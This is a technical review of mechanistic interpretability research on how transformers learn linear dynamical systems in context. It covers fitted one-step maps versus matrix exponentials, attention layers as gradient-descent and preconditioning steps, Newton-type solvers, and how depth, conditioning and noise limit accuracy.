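"The network uses the matrix exponential" can mean that it multiplies the state by a matrix equal to exp(AΔt), or that it works out AΔt and then computes the exponential. As with w in the regression task, the evidence supports the first meaning but gives very little information about where the matrix comes from. The argument for this is mathematical and doesn't rely on further experiments with the networks.

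Without noise, exp(AΔt) is simply the one-step map, and two transitions are usually enough to determine it. The example spring passes through

(1, 0), (0.5403, −0.8415), (−0.4161, −0.9093)

Multiplying W by (1, 0) picks out its first column, so the first column is (0.5403, −0.8415). The next transition then requires

0.5403 × (first column) − 0.8415 × (second column) = (−0.4161, −0.9093)

Solving this gives a second column of (0.841, 0.540), and therefore

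W = [[0.540, 0.841], [−0.841, 0.540]]

This is exp(AΔt), found by multiplying, subtracting and dividing. The calculation used no power series, no sine or cosine, and no value for ω, Δt or A.

Scientists routinely get the map from one state to the next by fitting it to observed transitions. Dynamic mode decomposition, a method for modeling systems from data, does this by least squares. *ReLaX* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, gives the formula, which contains no exponential.

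A network that fits W from transitions would pass all of the tests. Its hidden states would encode exp(AΔt), because W equals exp(AΔt), and it would predict better when it encoded W better. Replacing its hidden state with one generated from exp(AΔt) would preserve its predictions, and using a false Δt would shift them in the expected way, because the false value changes W. The conclusion that Kantamneni and colleagues draw holds if it is read narrowly, as a claim about multiplication. The name "matrix exponential method" also implies that the network computes the exponential, which they did not test.

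The synthetic control even counts slightly against the stronger reading, that the networks compute exp(AΔt). To do that, a network must first have AΔt, or something equivalent such as ω and Δt. The control indicates that the traces of AΔt in the hidden states may be only by-products of exp(AΔt). This weakens the case for the Euler step, but it also removes the only evidence that the networks represented the exponential's input. They might still have represented it nonlinearly, which the linear probes would have missed.

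Could a network that knew all its training systems to be frictionless springs have a reason to exponentiate? It could then predict from a single transition, before a general 2 × 2 map is determined. But simple arithmetic is enough here too. For two successive states (q₀, v₀) and (q₁, v₁), the spring's equations give

cos ωΔt = (q₀v₀ + q₁v₁) / (q₀v₁ + q₁v₀)

as long as the denominator is not zero. The next state follows exactly from the last two:

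x(t+1) = 2 cos(ωΔt) x(t) − x(t−1)

In the example, the first formula gives 0.5403 and the second gives (−0.4161, −0.9093), the correct third state. This method needs only one intermediate number. It resembles a multistep method, but the coefficient of x(t) changes with the spring, so it was not among the three candidates.

The published scores don't fully rule out the possibility that the network uses only the cosine. A network that stored only the cosine would encode the diagonal of exp(AΔt) but not the other two entries, and the best network's score of 0.84 suggests that it encoded more than that. But a hidden state generated from exp(AΔt) includes the cosine, while AΔt contains no linear information about it, so exp(AΔt) would outperform AΔt in the intervention test even if the network used only the cosine.

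### Two past positions instead of a matrix

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a rule of this kind in a much smaller network. They gave it only the position of a lightly damped spring, for which the exact rule is

q(t+1) = a₁q(t) + a₂q(t−1)

where a₁ and a₂ depend on the spring and the time step. To isolate attention, they used one layer with one head, and removed both the MLP and the direct path by which a position's own hidden state bypasses attention. Softmax makes both attention weights positive, and the head multiplies both past positions by the same output constant, so it can only produce coefficients with the same sign.

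For a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per meter, sampled 25 times a second, the coefficients a₁ and a₂ are both negative (−0.44 and −0.98), and the network reproduced the oscillation and its natural frequency. At a stiffness of 500, a₁ is positive while a₂ is still negative, and the predictions no longer showed a clear peak at the natural frequency. Adding a second head with an output constant of the opposite sign solved the problem. Because a₁ has the same sign as a cosine, the single head fails for a lightly damped spring when the time step is shorter than about a quarter of a period, even though approximate methods work best at short steps.

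In a system of two coupled masses, four past readings of one mass's position were enough to recover both natural frequencies, but three were not. The system has four state variables, for which an exact linear rule generally needs four past readings.

These experiments show what a single attention layer can represent. They do not settle what happened in the 25 networks, which kept the direct path and had up to five layers. Duthé and colleagues also worked with one spring at a time, so their network could store constants in its weights instead of inferring them from context. (Their introduction credits Kantamneni and colleagues with showing that attention acts as a weighted average of past states with limited frequency behavior, but the oscillator study did not test this.)

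### Experiments that would separate a fitted map from an exponential

The clearest test would vary the time step within each series and give the network the interval as an input. Every transition would then have a different map, so there would be no single W to fit. Suppose the network is given the example spring's state at times 0, 1 and 2 and has to predict its state at time 3.5. Applying W repeatedly gives (−0.990, −0.141) at time 3 and (−0.654, 0.757) at time 4, but not the state at time 3.5, which is (−0.936, 0.351). To get that, the network needs exp(1.5A) or an equivalent, so it has to separate the spring's properties from the length of the step.

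Accurate predictions in this test would show that the network can do more than fit one map, but an intervention would be needed to show how. If the network infers ω and then applies the exact solution, changing the encoding of ω in an early layer should change the later encoding of exp(AΔt) and shift the predictions for every requested interval by the amounts the formula gives. A network that interpolates between nearby observed states should not respond this way.

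Researchers could run two other tests on the existing networks. One is to feed them a sequence from a map that is not the exponential of any real matrix, such as [[0.9, 0], [0, −0.8]]. This map has a determinant of −0.72, while the exponential of a real matrix always has a positive determinant. A network that fits a general map could predict the sequence, but one that estimates a real AΔt and exponentiates it could not. Only success would be informative, because a network trained on nothing but springs might fail for many reasons.

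The other is to measure the error after one transition and again after two. A general 2 × 2 map takes two transitions to determine, so a low error after one would mean the network exploits the special form of the spring's equations. Restricting how far back attention can reach would test the same thing, but it may also change which method the network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that context length determined whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits fitted the curve or represented forces.

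Other work from 2025 and 2026 is related to this question but does not answer it. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* raises the question for trained networks but does not investigate it. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports features that track energy inside pretrained language models as they forecast physical systems, but does not identify the numerical method the models use.

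The closest experiment so far is in *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (Ahmed and Yang, 2026). Its transformers receive noisy measurements taken at random times and must predict the state at a given time, so a single fitted one-step map cannot solve the task. Ahmed and Yang prove that a transformer can solve it by estimating the unknown parameters and then applying an approximation of the equation's solution. They trained 16-layer transformers on four families of equations, and predictions generally improved as the context grew, even beyond the length used in training.

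Only some of the four families test whether the network computes an exponential. In the linear family, the state always decays at the same rate, so the network could store the curve exp(−t) in its weights. Logistic growth, in which a population grows quickly and then levels off, is a better test. Its growth rate r varies between sequences and its solution contains exp(−rt), so an accurate network must somehow combine an unknown rate with a new time.

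In the linear family, Ahmed and Yang also compared networks that predicted the state directly with a two-part procedure, in which a transformer estimated the parameters and the exact formula then gave the state. The direct predictions were usually slightly worse. This would be expected if the network estimated the parameters internally and then applied the solution imperfectly, but a network could make similar errors without taking those two steps. Ahmed and Yang say the comparison cannot show whether the networks learned such a procedure. Combining their irregular time steps with the interventions from the oscillator study would test this directly.

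## How does the network work out a linear system's rule from its trajectory?

The interventions on the oscillator networks suggest that the networks multiply the state by the one-step map W, but don't show how they estimate W from the context. The usual least-squares formula requires a matrix inverse, while attention mainly multiplies and adds. Researchers have therefore focused on iterative methods, which approach the least-squares answer by repeated multiplication and addition.

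### Gradient descent on the context

Let Φ be a trial value of W. Its error on the transitions seen up to time t is

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖x(i+1) − Φ x(i)‖², for i from 1 to t−1

Gradient descent starts from a guess Φ₀ and moves it in the direction that reduces L fastest. One step with learning rate η gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σᵢ [x(i+1) − Φ₀ x(i)] x(i)ᵀ

The term in square brackets is the guess's error on one transition, and x(i)ᵀ is the state x(i) written as a row. Engineers train neural networks with the same procedure, but here the data are the context, and Φ changes while the network's weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for an optimizer like this one, which a network acquires through training.

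The network only needs the prediction Φ₁x(t). If the initial guess is zero, this is

Φ₁ x(t) = η Σᵢ x(i+1) [x(i) · x(t)]

A layer of linear attention can compute this weighted-sum form of the prediction without forming the matrix Φ₁. The query is x(t), the key is x(i) and the value is x(i+1).

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues give weights that make the correspondence exact for any initial guess. The hidden state at position t has three parts:

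e(t) = [Φ₀x(t), x(t), x(t−1)]

These are the initial prediction, the present state and the previous state. Let Q, K and V be the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and let P map the result back into the hidden state. Only two products of these matrices matter. The first sets the attention weights:

KᵀQ = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, I, 0]]

Each entry is a block the same size as W. The identity matrix in the third row and second column pairs the third part of an earlier hidden state with the second part of the current one. The weight on position i is therefore x(i−1) · x(t).

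The second product determines what the layer takes from position i:

PV = [[0, ηI, −ηΦ₀], [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]]

Its first row multiplies x(i) by η and x(i−1) by −ηΦ₀ and adds the results. This gives η[x(i) − Φ₀x(i−1)], which is η times the initial guess's error in predicting x(i) from x(i−1). The rows of zeros leave the two stored states unchanged.

The layer multiplies these errors by the attention weights and adds them up. The total is the change that one gradient step makes to the prediction, so adding it to the first part of the hidden state turns Φ₀x(t) into Φ₁x(t). The layer does this at all positions in parallel, using only the transitions up to each position.

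A network that ran only this construction would fail the encoding test from the oscillator study. Reversing the sign of every state in a trajectory leaves W unchanged but reverses the sign of every number in the hidden state. If a trajectory and its sign-reversed copy are equally likely, as they were in the oscillator data, a linear probe on these hidden states can't recover anything about W. The best oscillator network encoded the one-step map with an R² of 0.84, so it must have computed something beyond this construction, perhaps with softmax attention or its MLPs.

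### The right learning rate depends on the data

A system with a single state variable shows the weakness of one gradient step. W is then just a number, and for the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 it is 0.5. One step from zero gives η(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 0.625η, so a learning rate of 0.8 produces exactly 0.5. Now double every entry. The rule is still to halve the state, but all the products are four times as large:

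| Sequence | Σ x(i+1)x(i) | Σ x(i)² | One step with η = 0.8 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

For the doubled sequence, the network would predict 1 as the next entry instead of 0.25. More steps at the same rate would make the estimate worse, because each step multiplies its error by 1 − ηΣx(i)², which is −3 here. A rate of 0.2 solves the doubled sequence in one step but leaves three quarters of the error on the original.

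The ideal learning rate is 1/Σx(i)², which the network must compute from the context. With several state variables, different directions can need different rates, and dividing by this sum becomes multiplying by the inverse of a matrix. This rescaling of the data is called preconditioning.

### Using attention to precondition the data

Let S be the matrix whose columns are the past states x(1) to x(t−1), and let

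M = SSᵀ + I/λ

The term I/λ comes from a penalty on large entries in Φ, and it guarantees that M has an inverse. The prediction from least squares with this penalty is

Φ̂ x(t) = Σᵢ x(i+1) [x(i) · z], where z = M⁻¹x(t)

This is the formula for one gradient step from zero, with η = 1 and z in place of x(t). If earlier layers can turn x(t) into z, a single step gives the full least-squares answer. Without the penalty, z is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for the original sequence and 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the doubled one. The predictions are 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125 and 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, and both are correct.

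Von Oswald and colleagues prove that layers of linear attention can approximate z step by step. Starting from z₀ = x(t), each layer computes

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + αₖ[x(t) − Mzₖ] + βₖ[zₖ − zₖ₋₁]

The first bracket is zero once zₖ equals M⁻¹x(t), so it measures how far the approximation still has to go. The number αₖ sets the step size, and βₖ carries over part of the previous change, which speeds up convergence. With αₖ = 1 and βₖ = 0, the iteration adds up the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). The version with both settings is the Chebyshev iteration, a standard method for solving linear equations. (The recursion in the paper's methods section omits the term x(t), but the appendix includes it for the Neumann series.)

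Each step involves only scaling and addition, apart from computing SSᵀzₖ. This product equals Σᵢ x(i)[x(i) · zₖ], which linear attention can compute with zₖ as the query and x(i) as both key and value. One step size can now work for both example sequences. With α = 0.3 and no carry-over, each layer multiplies the error by 0.625 on the original sequence and by −0.5 on the doubled one, so both converge.

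Repeated gradient steps would also converge at that rate, but a stack of one-step layers would not reproduce them exactly because attention can only look backward. In the second layer, position t would combine errors calculated at earlier positions, each using its own estimate of W based on less data. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore expect such a stack to be biased and slower than true gradient descent. The iteration for z avoids this problem because it needs only the original past states, which the network can keep available in every layer.

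Another approach is to design the algorithm around this restriction. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) constructs a stack of identical two-head layers, with either linear or softmax attention, whose error on orthogonal linear systems shrinks to zero as the context grows. The method is related to the Kaczmarz algorithm, which corrects an estimate using one equation at a time. With linear attention, the stack is guaranteed to reach its final prediction once it has as many layers as the context has states. The networks in the experiments had at most seven layers for 50 states, so this guarantee did not cover them.

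### What the weights of trained networks show

All these constructions need consecutive states of the system in the same hidden state, but a standard transformer receives one state per position, so an early layer must copy the previous state into the current position. This step is called token binding. Sander and Peyré prove that one softmax layer with two heads, followed by a feedforward layer, can do this to any accuracy.

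Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces such a layer. They trained seven-layer softmax transformers on systems with ten state variables, with one state at each position. A linear probe on the first attention layer's output at position 50 recovered state 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier states. First-layer attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, concentrated on the current and previous positions.

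To study the rest of the computation, they also trained networks with only linear attention, on inputs in which each state already came with its predecessor. The one-layer network's loss fell to that of one gradient step with the best learning rate and initial guess, and its matrix products developed the block pattern of the construction. When they averaged the trained products with those of the construction, the loss hardly changed. The one-layer result is the strongest evidence in the study because it identifies the calculation from the weights themselves.

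The same pattern appeared when the training systems had states that shrink over time. It did not appear when every training sequence came from the same W, so there was no rule to infer from the trajectory. In this control, a one-layer network did far better than one gradient step, and its weights had less structure. Probing six-layer networks for z gave very weak results. Training on linear trajectories therefore does not by itself produce the weight pattern or the stronger probe results.

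Six-layer networks trained on varied systems are harder to interpret. Each head's two matrix products contain 3,200 numbers, arranged in blocks that are nearly multiples of the identity matrix, so Von Oswald and colleagues could describe each head with 16 parameters. The compressed network reached almost the same loss as the original. Multiples of the identity treat all state variables alike, as one would expect from a general method for estimating W. However, it is not directly clear from the 16 parameters which method this is, and Von Oswald and colleagues say they could not match the compressed formula exactly to their construction.

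Von Oswald and colleagues trained one set of linear probes to decode the next state and another to decode z. Both became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. In the pure preconditioning construction, the next state should be decodable only after the final gradient step, because the earlier layers work only on z. They conclude that the network uses a hybrid method, which improves its prediction from layer to layer while also preconditioning the data. The network's errors were almost the same as those of six steps of their construction. This match is more convincing because they tuned those steps for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

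### Softmax networks

Standard transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and one state per position, gave similar results. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with context length in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the construction. Probes for the next state and for z again improved with depth. The match between layers and steps is slightly puzzling, because the first layer binds tokens, which leaves only two or six layers for the fit. The MLPs or additional heads may make up for the missing layer, or the networks may use a somewhat faster method.

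Softmax attention can approximate linear attention if its inputs are small. The exponential of a small number u is close to 1 + u, so the attention weights are nearly a constant plus a linear term, and a second head can cancel the constant. To test whether trained networks operate in this range, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. With enough state variables, the network worked almost as well as before, unless they replaced the first layer. This exception makes sense because the first layer copies the previous state, which requires sharply focused attention.

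The tested systems had 4 to 60 variables, and the linear approximation was worse for the smaller ones. A spring has only two variables, so the oscillator networks may have relied on softmax in a way that these networks did not. Because only one layer was replaced at a time, it is also unclear how well a network would work with all its later layers linear.

Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A two-layer network with softmax attention followed by this layer predicted better than the standard transformers, but the gap shrank as the standard transformers got deeper. This is consistent with the standard networks approximating least squares, although any other good approximation would also shrink the gap.

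### Fitting a rule or finding a precedent

Token binding is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that other researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models. The second half finds earlier states that resemble the present one and copies what followed them:

prediction = Σᵢ aᵢ x(i+1), where the weights aᵢ are the softmax of β x(i) · x(t)

A large β puts nearly all the weight on the best match.

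The spring that passes through (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) shows how this differs from least squares. The present state is the negative of the first, so least squares gives the first state's successor a weight of −1 and the second state's successor a weight of 0. The prediction is −(0, −1) = (0, 1), which is correct. The induction head can't use negative weights, so it can only predict some mixture of (0, −1) and (−1, 0), whatever the value of β.

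Close matches also become rare as the number of state variables grows. When von Oswald and colleagues increased this number and lengthened the context in proportion, the matching method's errors rose even with the best β, while the errors of least squares changed little. This result and the nearly linear later layers make it unlikely that the networks trained on larger systems use matching.

Another experiment tested the networks on a task they had not trained on. Their input was a sequence of unrelated pairs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with y = Wx for every pair. A network that binds each entry to its predecessor should also treat the step from y₁ to x₂ as a transition, though x₂ is random. Least squares makes the same mistake if it fits all adjacent entries, and its error first rises and then falls as more pairs arrive. The networks' errors followed a similar curve. This is better evidence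 for least squares than agreement on ordinary trajectories, because few other methods would make this mistake. Inserting a learned separator between the pairs improved the predictions considerably.

### Partly observed and nonlinear systems

When one observation does not determine the next, several together can. For the camera that records 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, each reading is the negative of the one two steps earlier, so a linear rule based on the last two readings predicts perfectly. In general, stack the last k observations into one vector:

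u(t) = [y(t−k+1), …, y(t)]

Von Oswald and colleagues show that, without noise, a fixed matrix normally takes u(t) to u(t+1) if k times the number of measured variables is at least the number of state variables. The network can then estimate this matrix by the same least-squares methods, without estimating the system's state or knowing W and C. (With noise, a longer window can be worthwhile.)

Each observation in the experiments had five measured variables and the state had 15, so three observations were enough in principle. As expected, the networks learned to bind over a longer range. At position 50, probes on the first layer recovered observations 46 to 49 with low error, making five with the current observation. Networks with larger hidden states bound earlier observations more clearly. The seven-layer network's errors closely followed those of seven steps of the construction applied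 to stacked observations.

The nonlinear systems followed x(t+1) = W g(x(t)) plus noise, where g is a small MLP. The simulator drew a new W for each sequence but kept g the same. A network could therefore learn g during training, store it in its own MLPs, and estimate W by least squares on the transformed states. Linear probes on the early MLP layers recovered both g(x(t)) and g(x(t−1)). Given the true g, seven steps of the construction produced nearly the same errors as the network. The network needs to infer only the linear map W in context, so these results do not show that it can infer an unfamiliar nonlinear function from a trajectory.

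### When training leads to a gradient step

Sander and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention minimizes its training loss by taking one gradient step from zero, with a learning rate close to 3/(2T) when the maximum context length T is large. They assumed that each position already contains two consecutive states, that the network's weight matrices have a simple block form, and that all the matrices W commute (applying two of them in either order gives the same result).

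This rate is a compromise between context lengths. All state variables in the systems have size one, so the sum of squares grows with the context, and the ideal rate for a long context of length t is about 1/t. The learned rate matches the ideal at two thirds of the maximum length, but it is too small for shorter contexts and about 50% too large at the maximum length. This is the same scaling problem as with the doubled sequence.

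The best solution changes if each position contains only one state. Sander and colleagues found that when all the matrices are rotations in the same fixed planes, a layer can predict perfectly using the identity W² = 2cos(θ)W − I for rotation by an angle θ. Applying this identity to the second-to-last state gives the formula that predicts a frictionless spring from its last two states, without gradient descent. Their proof covers layers that base the prediction on the second-to-last state, with a separate θ for each plane. The result shows that the best algorithm depends on both the family of systems and the input format. If the training systems have enough in common, the network may not need a general fitting procedure.

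Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the training process in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. They also used one layer of linear attention, consecutive states in each position and commuting matrices, but divided the attention output by the number of transitions, which removes the dependence on context length. They prove that training converges to weights that implement one gradient step from zero if the variables of the starting state are independent with mean zero and the initial weights have a suitable diagonal form.

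That step can still predict badly. When the starting values follow a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only one fifth of the true value, however long the context. With long contexts, the prediction for a variable is ηs² times the true value, where s is the variable's starting size. Training chooses η to make the average of (ηs² · s − s)² as small as possible, which gives

η = average of s⁴ / average of s⁶ = 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²)

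for a normal distribution with variance σ². Since the average of s² is σ², the average of ηs² is 1/5. The largest starting values dominate the loss and force a low rate on all the others. The problem disappears if each sequence starts with a single nonzero variable that always has the same size. Training then finds the right rate, and the predictions converge to the true values.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that when every sequence starts with all variables equal to one, a transformer trained with unrestricted weights does not learn plain gradient descent. In simulations, the algorithm it learned looked more like gradient descent with preconditioning built into the weights.

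These theorems cover one layer, and deeper networks do not simply add one gradient step per layer. In experiments with five state variables and matrices that did not commute, Sander and colleagues found that linear-attention networks with up to three layers did as well as gradient descent with the same number of steps. Beyond three layers, gradient descent was more accurate than linear attention by orders of magnitude, while full transformers with softmax and MLPs did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues' six-layer networks, which had four heads per layer, did match the study's construction, so the number of heads may matter.

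### Division without iteration

With one input variable, preconditioning is just division, and transformers have a component that divides. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, used it to build a two-layer network that calculates the least-squares line directly. If V is the variance of the inputs in the context and C is their covariance with the outputs, the prediction for a new input u is

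ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second, linear attention computes C and V, and places V and −V in the hidden state as its largest entries. The standard deviation is then proportional to V, so normalization turns the entry that contains C into one that contains C/V.

Hagiwara trained ten networks of this form on contexts of 50 noisy pairs, with the least-squares prediction as the target. In the most accurate network, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer had a correlation of 0.97 with 1/V. The network's output was almost exactly ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄), which confirms that training succeeded but doesn't show how the network did the division. He concludes that the network uses his closed-form method, apart from differences that arise because many sets of weights can compute the same output.

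The correlation supports this for the network he analyzed, but it exceeded 0.9 in only one of the other nine. One network with a correlation of 0.35 had a mean squared error of 0.000095, lower than the 0.000109 of the network with the highest correlation, 0.99. High accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require the closed-form method. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate had an error of 0.000061, nearly as low as the best network's 0.000058. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for four such steps, so small networks may have learned division instead.

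The experiment used independent pairs, not trajectories. Working out the rule of a linear system with one state variable requires the same kind of division, so a network could use layer normalization there too. With several variables, the network would need to invert a matrix, which takes more than one division.

### Different solvers, same predictions

The evidence for deep networks rests mainly on matching errors and successful probes, and both fit more than one algorithm. The problem with matching errors can be stated exactly. Suppose one network takes k + 1 gradient steps from zero at rate α on the least-squares loss with the penalty. Another starts from αx(t), runs k preconditioning steps with step size α and no carry-over, and then takes one gradient step with η = 1. Both predict

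Σᵢ x(i+1) [x(i) · z], where z = α[I + (I − αM) + … + (I − αM)ᵏ] x(t)

The two networks would agree on every possible sequence, so no comparison of their outputs could tell them apart.

Faster solvers are also possible. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained transformers on independent input–output pairs and compared the prediction from each layer with iterative Newton's method. This method improves an estimate N of the inverse of a matrix A by repeating

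N → 2N − NAN

When Newton's method starts from a small multiple of the identity, k iterations give the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations, and that some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The networks also coped well with data that varied much more in some directions than others. Such data slows gradient descent but not Newton's method.

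This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer on that task, but it does not single out Newton's method. Fu and colleagues note that other researchers have since found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic it. The result also does not transfer directly to trajectories. Von Oswald and colleagues' seven-layer networks did about as well as seven Chebyshev steps and worse than an exact solver, so they showed no sign of running three Newton iterations per layer. Differences in network size and training data could explain the gap.

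The probes narrow the choice of algorithm somewhat, because a network that only took gradient steps would not need z. But z always has a positive average dot product with x(t), which is present in the network from the start, so a probe for z will partly succeed even before any preconditioning. The probe's improvement from layer to layer is therefore more informative than its score. That improvement is still only correlational evidence, and other methods that approximate M⁻¹x(t) would produce it too.

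Changing the encoded z could test whether the network uses it. If the last layer computes Σᵢ x(i+1)[x(i) · z], then doubling z just before that layer should double what the layer adds to the prediction. Replacing z with its value for a different M should change the prediction by exactly the amount the formula gives. The linear-attention networks would be the best ones to test first, because they have no layer normalization to undo the doubling.

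## How do depth, precision and correlated data limit the fit?

The linear-attention solvers described so far approximate M⁻¹x(t) by repeated multiplication and addition. Each layer adds only a few of these operations, so a network with a fixed number of layers has to stop before it reaches the exact answer, leaving an error whose size depends on the data.

### Dividing with a fixed number of multiplications

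An eigenvector of M is a direction in which M only multiplies by a number m, its eigenvalue. Applying M⁻¹ in that direction means dividing by m. If the preconditioning iteration starts from zero and uses the same step size α in every layer, k layers multiply by this instead:

(1/m) [1 − (1 − αm)ᵏ]

The relative error is (1 − αm)ᵏ. Varying α from layer to layer changes the formula, but the result is still a polynomial in m, and no polynomial equals 1/m over a range of values.

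Suppose M has eigenvalues 10 and 1 along the two coordinate axes, and the current state is (1, 1). The exact answer is z = (0.1, 1). The best single step size is 2/(10 + 1), or about 0.18, which leaves the same relative error in both directions. One layer gives (0.182, 0.182), six layers give (0.070, 0.700), and 23 layers give (0.101, 0.990), the first result within 1% of the exact answer.

What matters is the ratio κ of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With the best fixed step size, each layer multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The Chebyshev iteration and Newton's method need fewer steps to guarantee an error of at most 1% for every eigenvalue in the range:

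| κ | Fixed step size | Chebyshev | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 231 | 27 | 8 |

For large κ, the three columns grow roughly like κ, √κ and log κ. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear attention cannot improve on the last two rates. To be accurate on every noiseless regression problem in the range, a linear-attention network needs on the order of log κ layers, or √κ if its layers leave the stored inputs unchanged, as in preconditioned gradient descent. The proof shows that for any L-layer network and any regression problem, multiplying the example pairs by some factor between 1 and 2ᴸ makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct value.

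The relevant range therefore includes differences between contexts as well as between directions within one context. In the experiments, all ten input variables had the same variance within a context, but that variance differed between contexts, from 1 to a maximum of 2, 4 or 8, and wider ranges required more layers.

If the covariance of the inputs never changes, training can store the right scaling in the model's weights. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that depth helps linear attention in this case only when the context is short. When the covariance changes from context to context, depth helps even with unlimited context. Depth can also help for a reason unrelated to inverses. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, keep the input covariance fixed and limit how many numbers the layers can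 pass on in total. Under this limit, one layer is optimal if the unknown weights of the task follow a normal distribution. Several layers do better if those weights have a tree-like structure, because the output of an early layer determines what the next layer should measure.

Training on a narrow set of problems can produce weights that fail on other problems. Two layers with step sizes 0.1 and 1 solve the example above exactly, because each removes the error in one direction. For an eigenvalue of 5, however, the same layers leave a relative error of (1 − 0.5)(1 − 5) = −2, so the answer is three times the correct value. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for some training distributions, there are weights with the lowest possible training loss whose loss on slightly different data grows at least ninefold with every added layer. In both their theory and their experiments, networks that reuse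 the same weights in every layer are much more robust.

### Noisy trajectories and the failure of one layer

In a dynamical system, the covariance of the states depends on the unknown matrix W, so it changes between contexts. Cole, Lu and colleagues study the consequences in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*. Their systems are fully observed and start at zero, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction at each step. W is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between two fixed limits strictly inside the interval from 0 to 1. Apart from the noise, every system therefore decays toward zero without oscillating, which excludes the springs and rotations of the earlier experiments. The eigenvectors of W can still differ between systems.

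They measure error as the average squared distance between the prediction and Wx(T), for whichever W in the family makes it largest. They prove that, for long sequences, a linear transformer with a number of layers proportional to log T can reduce this error to order (log T)/T. Least squares has a comparable error, of order 1/T. The construction gives each position two consecutive states and uses the layers to run the fixed-step iteration for M⁻¹x(T).

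Logarithmic depth is enough because each layer reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. With κ = 10 and the best step size, reducing the squared relative error to 1/T takes about 12 layers for T = 100 and 23 for T = 10,000. More layers would help little because the noise already limits how accurately W can be estimated.

For a single layer of linear attention, they prove that the error cannot fall below a fixed positive value, however long the context. The proof covers systems with one state variable, where W is a number w. In the long run, the average of x(i)² approaches v = σ²/(1 − w²), and the average of x(i+1)x(i) approaches wv. The layer can only combine these averages with fixed coefficients a and b:

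prediction = (a·wv + b·v) x(T)

This equals the correct value wx(T) only if

aw + b = w(1 − w²)/σ²

The left side is a straight line in w and the right side is a curve. They meet at no more than two values of w between 0 and 1, so the layer is exact for at most two systems. If σ² = 1 and a and b make the layer exact at w = 0.5 and w = 0.9, then at w = 0.7 the layer multiplies the state by 0.535 instead of 0.7, and a longer context does not correct this error.

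If the inputs were independent draws from one known distribution, the layer could store the inverse covariance in its weights, and its error would vanish as the context grew. This fails on trajectories because the correct scaling, 1/v, depends on w.

The proof assumes that the layer has no MLP, computes its query only from the latest state and has weights below a fixed bound, which can be arbitrarily large. Cole and colleagues expect the result to hold for general linear layers and for several state variables, but don't prove it. The proof does not cover softmax attention or layer normalization, which can perform division.

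Both theorems concern what a network can represent. The lower bound also applies to trained layers of this form, since no choice of weights avoids it. The upper bound shows only that good weights exist, not that training finds them. Deeper networks predicted better in the paper's simulations, but the paper leaves open whether some fixed depth greater than one would be enough.

Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, studied a single attention layer on noisy, partly observed systems in which W and −W are equally likely. They prove that when the layer fits each observation from the one before it, weights that implement one gradient step minimize the training loss. The theorem does not apply to the family of systems in the lower bound, because that family has only positive eigenvalues and so cannot include both W and −W.

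Errors also matter more when a network forecasts from its own output. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves that linear attention approaches the best linear predictor on autoregressive data (series in which each value depends linearly on earlier ones) if it always receives the true past values. When it receives its own predictions instead, the errors compound and the forecasts collapse to the mean.

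### Systems that do not settle down

Keeping the eigenvalues of W below one in size also stops the states from growing. Otherwise, noise accumulates and the state can grow without limit. Even a small fixed error in the estimated matrix then causes growing prediction errors.

*State space models, emergence, and ergodicity* (Ziemann, Matni and Pappas, 2024) uses this to prove a lower bound on the number of parameters a learner needs. The learner predicts x(t+1) by multiplying x(t) by a matrix that depends on its parameters. The bound is the sum of the squared multiplicities of the system's eigenvalues of magnitude one or more. If the learner has fewer parameters than this, there are systems arbitrarily close to the original on which its average error grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

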